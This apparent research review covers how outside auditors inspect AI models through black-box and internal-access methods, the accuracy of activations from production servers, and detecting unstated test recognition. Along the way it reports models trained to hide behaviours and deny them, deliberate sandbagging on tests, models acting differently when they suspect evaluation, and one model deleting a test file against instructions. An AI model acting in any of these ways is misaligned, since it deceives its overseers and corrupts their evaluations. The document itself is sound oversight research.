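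These tests cover classification and the influence of input text. They don't show whether a circuit or an SAE feature found in Qwen exists in GPT-4o. Even the leave-one-out check takes many more queries when the target doesn't provide logprobs, because users have to estimate probabilities by sampling, which works badly when one answer is nearly certain.

### What internal access adds

Several research groups have compared auditors with and without access to the model's internals. Usually they fine-tune a model, called a model organism, to have a secret or a hidden behaviour, so that they know what the auditor should find.

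#### Hidden facts and behaviours

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret but deny knowing it. The secret was a particular word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. A small language model, the auditor, then had to guess it. When the auditor asked directly, the best black-box elicitation methods gave it success rates above 90% for the instruction and the gender. The logit lens and SAEs also helped in those two settings, but less. No method worked well for the secret word.

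According to the researchers, a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret often isn't in the activations. Tools that examine the model's internals helped the auditor more consistently on ordinary prompts, where the model had to use the secret.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each was trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden political loyalty, and not to confess to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and could make ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box and used a helper model to write many varied prompts. They raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

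Internal tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, internal tools made the agent slightly worse. Steering towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

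In one case, SAEs let the agent detect a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 for chat alone, but two black-box tools let it do so in 15 of 16. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to use good evidence. On a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general coding questions. A more capable agent might get more out of internal tools, although it would probably write better prompts too.

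#### When the model's explanation is misleading

Internal access should matter more when a model's own explanation can't be trusted. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* with 720 small models, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Some learned to explain the rule correctly, some learned to explain it falsely, and some learned no explanation. An auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict others. The table shows the auditor's accuracy.

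| Information for the auditor | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Plus RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plus logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Plus SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

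A truthful explanation helped auditors most. Without one, only gradients and RelP, a gradient variant with modified backward rules, reliably helped. Their scores for a field, such as a car's colour, depended mainly on whether the rule used that field. Logit lens results depended mostly on the field itself, whether or not the rule used it.

The main comparison omits an obvious alternative, leave-one-out scoring, which removes each field in turn and measures the change in logprobs. This would also show which fields matter, and it doesn't require gradients. The comparison therefore shows that RelP has an advantage over ten examples and an explanation, but it may not have one over leave-one-out scores.

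#### Behaviours that nobody planted

The prediction test in *Would this change your answer?* used behaviours that arose without special training. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or SAEs than with the transcript alone. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and after Claude Fable 5 had optimised the prompts and settings for each tool overnight.

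The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never that this part caused the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions stated this causal link for 0.6% of the edits that mattered. In each published case the researchers examined where an autoencoder had suggested why a model misbehaved, Opus could guess the explanation from a description of the behaviour alone.

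This test favours black-box methods in one respect, because every behaviour in it has a cause that editing the prompt can reveal. Internal tools are most needed for behaviours whose causes can't be found that way. Still, if a tool fails to identify causes that researchers can check, that is a reason to trust it less on behaviours whose causes they can't check.

#### Models built to fool auditors

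The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder test with human auditors, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models. Two deliberately underperformed on tests, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompting and probes, the auditors had classified one model correctly and had labelled all three harmless models as underperforming.

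Probes gave better evidence than black-box methods on one of the underperforming models, but they also responded to the odd habits, and the auditors didn't know how far to trust them. In a second phase, the auditors could train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every underperforming model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. An outsider could run this training through a fine-tuning API without seeing any activations.

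#### How the test models were made

The results of all these comparisons, except the one on natural behaviours, depend on how researchers trained the test models. Cywiński and colleagues report that, in an earlier draft of their paper, internal tools looked unrealistically good on the secret-word models because the training data contained too little unrelated text. The same concern applies to the clearest successes of internal access, including the natural language autoencoder audit, which also targeted a specially trained model.

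Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models to show one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and matched the strength of the quirk across training methods. Success at finding the quirk with activation oracles, steering and two kinds of lens still varied widely. The quirk was often harder to find when they mixed it into a model's normal training, which is more realistic. It was usually harder still to find in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

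Poor training can also make internal tools look worse than they are. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that the *Pando* models had lost some of their general ability to chat, and retrained 80 of them with a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered the most ability, so some of its failure in the table above may come from damaged models. Damage can affect black-box auditing too. One *Pando* model had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", and gave no reason when asked for one.

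## How faithful activations from a production server are

Researchers ran most of the experiments described above on their own copies of a model, with full control over the software. A production server handles many users at once and takes shortcuts to save time and memory. Its activations can differ from those of a research run, and it may not compute any for some tokens.

### Rounding, batches and experts

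A computer rounds the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Between 256 and 512, for example, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and the total is then 258. GPUs usually add at higher precision, which makes these differences smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

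On a production server, the same prompt can produce slightly different activations at busy and quiet times. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the server combines requests that arrive together into a batch, and its GPU programs split up long sums differently for different batch sizes, so the order of addition can depend on other users. According to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (as summarised by the programmer Simon Willison), this varying load is the main reason nearly all model APIs are nondeterministic. In one of the company's tests, described in Lu's *Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Qwen3-235B produced 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests, even though it always picked its most likely token.

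Many servers also store weights in 8 or 4 bits. This changes the model in the same way for every request, so repeating a prompt doesn't reveal the change. Some servers round the stored keys and values too, which should change the activations of every later token that attends to them.

In mixture-of-experts models, a small rounding error could send a token to a different expert when two experts have nearly equal router scores, and that expert would add a different vector to the residual stream. The effects of rounded keys and values and of expert switching are inferred from how the models work, not from measurements.

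### Missing and mislabelled activations

With continuous batching, new requests join the batch as others finish, so one forward pass might contain a whole prompt from one user and a single new token from each of fifty others. Chunked prefill also splits a long prompt across several passes. Software that returns activations has to find each user's tokens and join the pieces in the right order. Schmitt-Ulms described vLLM's extraction feature as compatible with chunked prefill, but vLLM's *extract hidden states* documentation tells users to turn chunked prefill off.

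With prefix caching, a hook can miss activations for the start of a prompt because the server reuses stored keys and values instead of processing those tokens again. According to *PrefixBench-H100* (2026), vLLM divides prompts into blocks of 16 tokens by default and reuses any block at the start of a prompt that it has already processed. If two requests share a 1,000-token system prompt and each adds a 50-token question, the server can reuse 62 full blocks, or 992 tokens, so a hook captures only the last 58 tokens of the second request. The server's owner can turn caching off or save the activations along with the keys and values. vLLM's extraction feature stores them in the same kind of memory as the keys and values, and LMCache's *Hidden states* describes a separate store with matching blocks. Saved activations may come from an earlier run with a different batch.

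In speculative decoding, the large model checks several of the draft model's tokens in one pass. It computes activations for rejected tokens too, and the server has to discard these so that users don't receive vectors for tokens that aren't in the answer. Checking several tokens at once can also change the rounding. monishver11's *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a vLLM test comparing speculative with ordinary decoding that sometimes failed on one type of GPU, even though vLLM was supposed to give the same results for any batch.

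An ordinary Python hook doesn't run when a serving engine replays recorded GPU operations, so it could miss activations without an error message. The usual solution is to turn replay off, but the engine may then use different GPU programs, so the activations would not exactly match those in normal service. Even hooks that work with replay can slightly change the output, as Yu and colleagues found for queries and keys.

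The model may also process text that the user didn't send, such as a hidden system prompt added by the owner. This prompt shifts the positions of the user's tokens, and the tokens can attend to it, which changes their activations. vLLM's feature saves token IDs along with the activations, so returning both would reveal the hidden text. To keep the text secret, the owner could instead report its length and a code that changes whenever the text does. The owner can also replace the model without changing its name. A probe trained on the old model would still return scores, with no sign that they had become less accurate.

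### How vLLM-Lens keeps track of requests

*vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in from the UK AI Security Institute, handles several of these problems. Users can read the residual stream at chosen layers or add steering vectors by setting options in an ordinary vLLM request. One batch can contain requests with different options.

For each forward pass, vLLM keeps a list of where each request's tokens start and another list of request names. If the requests start at positions 0, 5 and 6 and the batch ends after position 8, the first request has five tokens, the second has one and the third has three. The plug-in uses these lists to steer or copy only the intended requests' rows. It compresses the copies without loss and keeps them in the host computer's memory until the answer is complete. It then removes any activations beyond the end of the answer, because vLLM often runs slightly past the point where an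 answer stops.

Large models also need tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's matrices across several GPUs. Each GPU computes a partial result from some of the attention heads and neurons. An operation called all-reduce then adds the partial results and gives every GPU the total. Every GPU therefore has the same residual stream, and the plug-in reads it from one of them. Steering has to change the copy on every GPU, or the copies would differ.

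This shortcut doesn't work for heads and neurons, because each GPU has different ones. DMI-Lib records each GPU's parts separately and labels them so users can put them together.

The plug-in's developers tested its speed by generating 1,000 answers with the 30-billion-parameter model OPT-30B on one GPU and recording one layer's residual stream at every token. The plug-in was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's Transformers library, 10.6 times as fast as NNsight's vLLM version and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without recording. The developers had optimised the plug-in on the same cluster, which may favour it. Its advantage over NNsight may not last, because in a provisional test a newer version of NNsight was as fast as the plug-in on one GPU, though 1.9 times slower on four.

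The plug-in can also spread a model over several machines. Using four machines, it ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.5 in under four and a half minutes. Its main limit is that users have to edit its code to add hook points outside the residual stream. The speed tests didn't measure how closely the activations match those from a full-precision run.

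### Measured variation between runs

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how much activations vary with batch size and number format. He ran Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B with batches of 4, 8 and 16 prompts, and computed the relative distance between activations a and b from two runs on the same prompt:

distance = ‖a − b‖ / ‖a‖

In bfloat16, changing the batch size typically gave a distance of 1.3% for Llama, 1.0% for Qwen and 0.5% for Gemma. For Gemma, this was slightly more than the effect of converting the model from 32-bit numbers to bfloat16. The other 16-bit format, float16, has three more bits of precision, and its errors were about eight times smaller. But float16 can't represent numbers above 65,504, and Gemma's activations exceeded this limit, so most of them were unusable.

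Khatri trained 768 probes to classify the sentiment of film reviews or identify spam. The table shows how often a probe classified the same example differently in two runs with different batch sizes or number formats.

| Where the probe reads | All examples | Same generated tokens | Different generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
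| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Most of the changes at generated tokens happened because the model had generated different text. With bfloat16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases and the 20th in 25%. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size never altered a recorded token or a verdict.

Most of these changes don't show up in overall accuracy because gains and losses nearly cancel out. At the 20th token, 2.76% of the verdicts had changed, but accuracy differed by only 0.31 percentage points. Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts one by one. To remove the effect of different text, a researcher can save the generated answer and run it through the model again as a prompt before applying the probe.

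The problem is probably worse on a busy server than in these tests. Khatri used small batches, dense models and fairly easy tasks, and didn't test quantised weights or tensor parallelism. A safety monitor with a strict threshold would have more borderline cases.

Small differences have more time to grow during long reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest. In bfloat16, the standard deviation of its accuracy across serving configurations reached 12.58 percentage points, though the contest has only 30 questions.

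Owners can avoid variation between batches by using GPU programs that always add numbers in the same order. vLLM's *batch invariance* describes a mode that does this on many recent GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) presents a similar mode that still allows chunked prefill, prefix caching and recorded GPU graphs. Both modes make quantisation errors exactly repeatable but don't correct them.

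### What quantisation changes

Quantisation seems to change broad directions in a model's activations only slightly. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, extracted steering vectors from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, at full precision and with quantised weights. The cosine similarity between the two versions of a vector was 0.989 to 0.998 with 8-bit weights and 0.945 to 0.990 with 4-bit weights. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) refitted a more complex steering method on 8-bit models. The average change that the method made to activations differed by only 2% to 3% after refitting, no more than when the method was refitted at full precision.

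A model's behavior can change even when a steering direction stays stable. Without steering, Mistral 7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 54.5% to 36.5% when its weights were quantized to 4 bits.

Probes can also work well on quantised models. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 on three 4-bit models, and *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) reports that probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in the upper layers. Both teams trained their probes on the quantised models, so the results show that the information survives quantisation, but not that a probe trained on the original model would still work.

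SAE features are less robust. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) applied the same SAE to a model's activations before and after rounding the model's weights. A feature counted as surviving if its strengths before and after rounding correlated above 0.9. The last column shows the change in perplexity, where lower perplexity means the model predicts text better.

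| Bits per weight | Surviving features, Pythia-70M | Surviving features, Gemma 2 2B | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved even though nearly a fifth of its features did not count as surviving. So if a model's owner says quantisation hasn't hurt performance, that is only weak evidence that its features survived. Weak features were the least likely to survive. At 6 bits, only 5% of Gemma features in the lowest quarter by peak strength survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter.

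The exact percentages may not apply to real servers. Duan simulated the simplest form of rounding, and more careful methods should do less damage. Gemma's perplexity was also unusually high before any rounding, which suggests a problem with the test.

*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) examines how quantisation affects individual neurons. The share of neurons that were always inactive hardly changed, but the number that contributed strongly to predictions did. In Mistral 7B's first layer, that number fell by 72%, from 513 to 142, with 4-bit weights. Singh and Sajjad observed no drastic change overall, but a fall this large would matter to a researcher studying that layer.

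Rounding the activations as well as the weights is riskier. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, studied 4-bit schemes in which the largest entry of each activation sets the rounding step. Any entry smaller than 1/14 of the largest becomes zero. If the largest entry is 20 times the typical (root-mean-square) size, every entry up to 1.4 times the typical size becomes zero. Zeroing these entries harmed the models' ability to retrieve information from the prompt far more than random noise of the same size did. Rotating the activations before rounding spreads out the large entries and avoids most of the problem.

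Low precision can erase small patching effects completely. In *PAHQ*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested an automated method that patches one connection at a time and keeps those that matter. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, its AUROC for identifying the known circuit fell from 0.98 at full precision to 0.53, close to chance, after simple rounding of weights and activations to 8 bits. Between 8 and 16, the 8-bit format they describe can represent only whole numbers, so adding 0.4 to 8 has no effect. Keeping only the head under test at 32 bits, and some other parts at 16, restored the AUROC to 0.96. The main experiments used GPT-2 and two smaller models, but larger models should lose small differences in the same way.

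### Which methods tolerate the errors

An error matters when it is large compared with what a method measures. Khatri found that batch-size errors have no consistent direction, so they should shrink when a probe or steering vector averages many activations. If noise and fine-tuning each change an activation by 1%, the noise in a single comparison is as large as the effect. Averaging over 10,000 texts reduces that noise to 0.01% if the errors are independent. Errors from quantised weights may not average out, because they can point the same way every time.

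Small errors matter more when a method uses a threshold. If an SAE feature is active only above 1.00, a 2% error can switch it off when its strength is 1.01 but hardly affects it when its strength is 5. Small errors can also change a ranking when candidates are nearly tied. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) tested a model fingerprint that records which token comes first in a ranking. Switching from 32-bit numbers to bfloat16 changed 2% of the results for one model and 80% for another, mostly where two candidates were almost equal.

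| Method | Likely effect of serving errors | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the prompt | Very few verdicts change | Measured for small batches and 16-bit formats |
| Probe on generated text | Verdicts change when the text does | Measured under the same conditions |
| Steering vector | Small change in direction at 8 bits, larger at 4 | Measured on models up to 9 billion parameters |
| SAE features | Weak features change first | Measured with simulated rounding |
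| Logit lens | The top token can change in near-ties | Inferred from other rankings |
| Patching with small effects | Effects can disappear | Measured on small models |
| Attribution graph | Features near their thresholds appear or disappear | Inferred |
| Analysis of expert routing | The chosen expert can change in near-ties | Inferred |

For patching, it makes sense to do the clean, altered and patched runs in a batch-invariant mode, so that the altered and patched runs differ only in the patch.

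### Checks a researcher can run

A user can do several checks before relying on a server's activations:

1. Compare the number of activations with the number of tokens. Missing vectors at the start suggest prefix caching, and extra ones suggest a hidden prompt or rejected draft tokens.
2. Send the same prompt 20 times, at busy and quiet hours, and compute the relative distances. In bfloat16, a distance of around 1% would match Khatri's results, while a much larger one suggests that something else has changed. A distance of exactly zero could mean that the server is batch-invariant or that it returned a saved result.
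3. Recompute the logits from the final residual vector and compare them with the server's logprobs.
4. With write access, patch an activation into the place it came from. The output should stay the same apart from rounding.
5. Compare a few hundred activations with a 32-bit reference run, layer by layer, and check whether the study's actual results change.
6. Repeat a fixed set of prompts every week to detect silent updates.

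The third check normally needs the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix. vLLM returns the last layer's vector before normalisation, so a user who forgets this step will get the wrong logits. For models like Llama, a version of the check also works without any weights. The difference between two tokens' logprobs is

log p(a) − log p(b) = (h / r) · v

where r is the root mean square of h's entries and v is the same for every prompt. In the small Llama model, v has 4,096 entries. A user with the two logprobs and the final vector for, say, 10,000 varied prompts can estimate v by regression and test it on new prompts. If the predictions are poor, the vectors and logprobs probably didn't come from the same computation. This only tests the final layer, whereas the fourth check can test any layer.

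The fifth check needs a reference, which researchers can produce themselves by running an open model but must get from the owner of a closed one. An exact match is possible in principle, and vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrates one for Qwen3 1.7B between a serving engine and separate training software.

### Verifying which model ran

The checks above assume an honest owner. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists changes a provider could make to save money without telling users, such as serving a smaller model at busy times, skipping layers, using fewer experts or accepting a draft model's tokens without checking them.

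Some tests need only the API's answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the distribution of one-token answers to trivial prompts as a model's fingerprint. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) compares a hosted model with a trusted copy and considers intermittent deviations, because a provider could send only some requests to a cheaper model. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes model equality testing, which compares samples from the API with samples from the original weights. With an average of ten samples per prompt, this method had a median power of 77.4% to detect various changes. For a closed model, outsiders can only compare new answers with old ones, which can reveal a change but not whether the model was originally the advertised one.

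Replaying an answer on a trusted copy is more sensitive. *DiFR* (2025) detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUROC above 0.999 from 300 generated tokens. The tester needs the weights and must reproduce how the server picks tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that some software skips the random draw when only one token is allowed, so the two copies' random numbers no longer match from then on. Speculative decoding complicates this further.

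If the provider cooperates, verification can include the model's internals. *From Models to Services* describes TOPLOC, in which the provider commits to compact fingerprints of intermediate activations. These fingerprints tolerate normal rounding but reveal changes to the model, prompt or precision. The paper also describes zkLLM, which produces a cryptographic proof of a correct run in under 15 minutes for models with up to 13 billion parameters. *FlashProve-Next* aims for proofs that anyone can check on an ordinary processor, without revealing a closed model's weights or number of layers.

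Testing only the output text doesn't verify the activations. A provider could generate the text with the advertised model and return activations from another copy, perhaps only because that copy is easier to instrument. To rule this out, the fingerprint or proof would have to cover the exported activations as well as the text.

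## What remains possible under each restricted interface

The owner of a closed model who wants to help outside researchers will probably offer only some forms of access. Nine interfaces cover most of the realistic offers:

1. Text only: the user sends prompts and receives answers.
2. Text and logprobs: the server also returns log-probabilities, including those of a response the user supplies.
3. Server-side scores: the server runs probes, lenses, SAEs or a tool that describes activations in words. It returns the results but no vectors.
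4. Raw residual readings under a quota: the user receives vectors from the residual stream, up to a few thousand of them.
5. Steering only: the user supplies contrasting prompts, and the server computes a vector from them, adds it during a run and returns the answer.
6. Residual read and write: the user can read, copy and change the residual stream at every layer and token, for thousands of prompts.
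7. Component-level read and write: the user can do the same with heads, attention patterns and neurons.
8. Gradients added: the server also returns gradients for any metric, including during an intervention.
9. Code beside the weights: the user's program runs on the owner's machines with full use of the weights, and a filter limits what leaves.

All of them except the first also return logprobs.

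### Which methods survive

The tables below mark each method as full, partial or lost, based on what the method requires and assuming that the owner implements the interface well. The first table covers the five interfaces that give no access to activations or only narrow access.

| Method | Text only | Text and logprobs | Server-side scores | Raw residual quota | Steering only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
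| Leave-one-out scores | Partial: needs repeated sampling | Full: direct measurement | Full: has logprobs | Full: has logprobs | Full: has logprobs |
| Linear probes | Lost: no activations | Lost: no activations | Full: server trains them | Full: thousands of vectors suffice | Lost: no readings |
| Logit lens | Lost: no activations | Lost: no activations | Full: server decodes | Partial: needs the unembedding matrix | Lost: no readings |
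| Finished SAEs | Lost: no activations | Lost: no activations | Full: server runs the encoder | Partial: owner must release the SAE | Partial: can add a feature but not clamp it |
| Activation oracles and NLAs | Lost: no activations | Lost: no activations | Full: server returns the text | Lost: the tool contains the model's weights | Lost: no readings |
| Training SAEs or transcoders | Lost: no activations | Lost: no activations | Lost: no vectors | Lost: quota too small | Lost: no readings |
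| Steering, concept injection | Lost: no writes | Lost: no writes | Lost: no writes | Lost: no writes | Full: server adds the vector |
| Activation patching | Lost: no writes | Lost: no writes | Lost: no writes | Lost: no writes | Lost: no copying between runs |
| Head circuits, attribution patching, attribution graphs | Lost: no internals | Lost: no internals | Lost: no writes or gradients | Lost: no writes or gradients | Lost: no readings or gradients |
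| Weight and checkpoint studies | Lost: no weights | Lost: no weights | Lost: no weights | Lost: no weights | Lost: no weights |

The second table covers the four deeper interfaces.

| Method | Residual read and write | Component read and write | Gradients added | Code beside the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out scores, probes | Full: logprobs and vectors | Full: logprobs and vectors | Full: logprobs and vectors | Full: only scores need to leave |
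| Logit lens | Full: copy the activation to the last layer | Full: copy the activation to the last layer | Full: copy the activation to the last layer | Full: has the unembedding matrix |
| Finished SAEs | Partial: owner must release them | Partial: owner must release them | Partial: owner must release them | Full: encoder runs on site |
| Activation oracles and NLAs | Partial: Patchscopes instead | Partial: Patchscopes instead | Partial: Patchscopes instead | Full: can train and run on site |
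| Training SAEs or transcoders | Partial: small ones only | Partial: small ones only | Partial: small ones only | Full: activations never leave |
| Steering, concept injection | Full: writes at every token | Full: writes at every token | Full: can also learn the vector | Full: any intervention |
| Activation patching | Partial: whole blocks only | Full: single heads and neurons | Full: single heads and neurons | Full: only the metric leaves |
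| Head circuits | Partial: finds layers, not heads | Full: path patching | Full: gradients speed up the search | Full: only results leave |
| Attribution patching | Partial: real patching, with more runs | Partial: real patching, with more runs | Full: one backward pass | Full: one backward pass |
| Attribution graphs | Partial: edges within one token | Partial: edges from forward passes | Full: with a finished transcoder | Full: can train the transcoder too |
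| Weight analysis | Lost: no weights | Lost: no weights | Lost: no weights | Partial: filter limits the detail |
| Checkpoint studies | Lost: one version of the model | Lost: one version of the model | Lost: one version of the model | Partial: if the owner adds checkpoints |

For several methods, scores are more useful than raw vectors, because the owner can compute them on a server with tools it wouldn't release. Raw vectors are better for trying an idea the owner hasn't implemented.

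Among the deeper interfaces, component-level access helps most with finding circuits. Gradients mostly save computing time, except in methods that search for a direction or train a tool through the model.

### Recognising a test without saying so

A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested could pass every safety evaluation and still misbehave in real use. Auditors therefore want to know whether a model recognises a test, even when it doesn't say so. In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, made this problem central to their case for deeper access. They cited figures showing that Claude Mythos Preview recognised a test without saying so in 6.5% of its turns, and said so in 0.8%.

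The figures come from the model's system card, the report that Anthropic published about its testing. Anthropic's researchers measured recognition in staged conversations:

1. They removed transcripts in which the scenario or the system prompt openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring.
2. They took the activation at the token just before each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its coming response.
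3. An activation verbaliser described it in words.
4. A language model graded the description for signs that Mythos Preview thought it was in a test. The researchers graded the written responses, including the reasoning, separately.

*Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of the card, lists all five categories in the card's chart.

| Signs of recognition | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
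| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

The model's text showed recognition of the test in 1.1% of turns, and the verbaliser detected only about a quarter of these cases. It may have missed the others, or the model may have recognised the test only after the one token that the verbaliser read. The true rate of unspoken recognition could be higher than 6.5%. It could also be lower, because verbalisers sometimes produce false descriptions.

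A control makes it less likely that the procedure often invents unspoken recognition. In 465 transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic, with about 2,700 turns, it found such recognition in only seven turns, or 0.3%. Anthropic cautions that false alarms could be more common in real situations with higher stakes, like those that many of the staged conversations imitated.

#### With text and logprobs

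An auditor who could read everything the model wrote would have found recognition of the test in 1.1% of turns and missed the 6.5%. Text can reveal much more when a model reasons openly about being tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might block its deployment or lead to the removal of its abilities. The model still answered nearly every question correctly, but its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising the test in 52% of samples, compared with 0% in a version of the test without that threat.

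The auditor needs the model's full reasoning for this, but ordinary users often get only a summary or nothing. Editing the reasoning helps too. In the experiment on OpenAI's o3, removing thoughts about being tested made covert actions more common. Apollo Research reports that inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

An auditor with access to logprobs could append a question such as "Is this a test?" to a transcript and compare the logprobs of "yes" and "no". This might reveal evaluation awareness that doesn't appear in the model's responses, but the question itself could also cause that awareness.

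#### With scores or raw vectors

Outsiders could have obtained the 6.5% figure from a server that ran the verbaliser for them without releasing any vectors, but not from one that offered only probes. The card's percentages come from the verbaliser alone, although Apollo Research's statement credits the figure to both probes and the verbaliser. Anthropic also built a difference-of-means probe from prompts that did or didn't describe the situation as a test. The probe's scores were noisy and only weakly related to the verbaliser's results.

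The probe was still useful as a second check. For example, one staged conversation cast Mythos Preview as a shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace and asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and reasoned about nuclear proliferation as if the request were real. The verbaliser described the conversation as a safety evaluation, and the probe's score for it was among the probe's top 5%.

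A quota of raw readings would have given the auditor enough data, since one vector for each of 2,700 turns takes up only about 44 MB at a width of 8,192. But the auditor couldn't have run the verbaliser, which contains the model's weights, and would have had only the noisy probe.

#### With steering

Measuring whether a model recognises that it is being tested doesn't show whether that recognition affects its behaviour. To test this, Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.6 away from several vectors related to being tested, and reported the results in the model's system card. One vector was the activations for a prompt about a simulated conversation minus those for a prompt about a real one. The researchers subtracted this vector at every layer, at about the greatest strength that didn't make the model's answers degenerate.

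Suppressing this vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the automated audits, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. It also made the model mention tests less often. The other vectors had much smaller effects, as did random vectors made from pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". In three tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero with or without steering.

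An outsider with steering and text could have obtained all of these results, but might have misinterpreted one of them. In the blackmail scenario, steering almost eliminated the model's statements that it was being tested. An activation oracle showed that unstated recognition of the test had fallen substantially but was still fairly common. Without the oracle, an auditor would probably have concluded that the steered model believed the scenario was real.

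The absolute level of unspoken recognition in this test is hard to interpret. Anthropic applied the oracle to 50 random tokens per transcript and counted the transcript as recognition if any answer mentioned a test. If the oracle gave a false alarm on 1% of tokens, and errors were independent, this rule would flag 39% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. The drop after steering is better evidence, because Anthropic used the same rule before and after.

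Anthropic repeated the steering audits on an early version of Mythos Preview, using three vectors, and got similar results. Misaligned behaviour became moderately more common but stayed below the level of unsteered Opus 4.6. Steering had little effect on deception, and no steered transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it.

These increases may occur because the model behaves worse when it believes a situation is real, in which case ordinary tests would understate how badly it behaves in real use. Anthropic suggests another explanation for Opus 4.6, which is that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, even with real users. Suppressing that suspicion would then make the model worse at noticing harmful requests, and its unsteered behaviour in tests would still be a fair guide to its behaviour with real users.

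#### With deeper access

Read and write access to the residual stream would help distinguish these explanations. An auditor could steer the model and use a probe to check whether it still represented the request as harmful. If it did but complied anyway, the first explanation would be more plausible. The auditor could also patch activations from a realistic version of a scenario into an obviously staged one to find the layers where the difference affects the model's decision.

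With component-level access, an auditor could find which heads carry the clue that a prompt is a test through to the model's response. With gradients, the auditor could use the score of a test-recognition probe as the metric and trace it back to the words that raised it. Evaluators could use these findings to make their tests more realistic.

Tools built from sparse dictionaries might completely miss a model's recognition that it is being graded. During training, Mythos Preview once deleted a test file after being told not to modify test files, and never mentioned being graded. Anthropic's verbaliser found thoughts about a grader at about 10% of the tokens. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features for knowingly breaking a rule were active, but none for graders were. Anthropic suspects its SAEs were too small to have learned a feature for graders. An attribution graph made from a similar dictionary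 would probably have left the grader out too.

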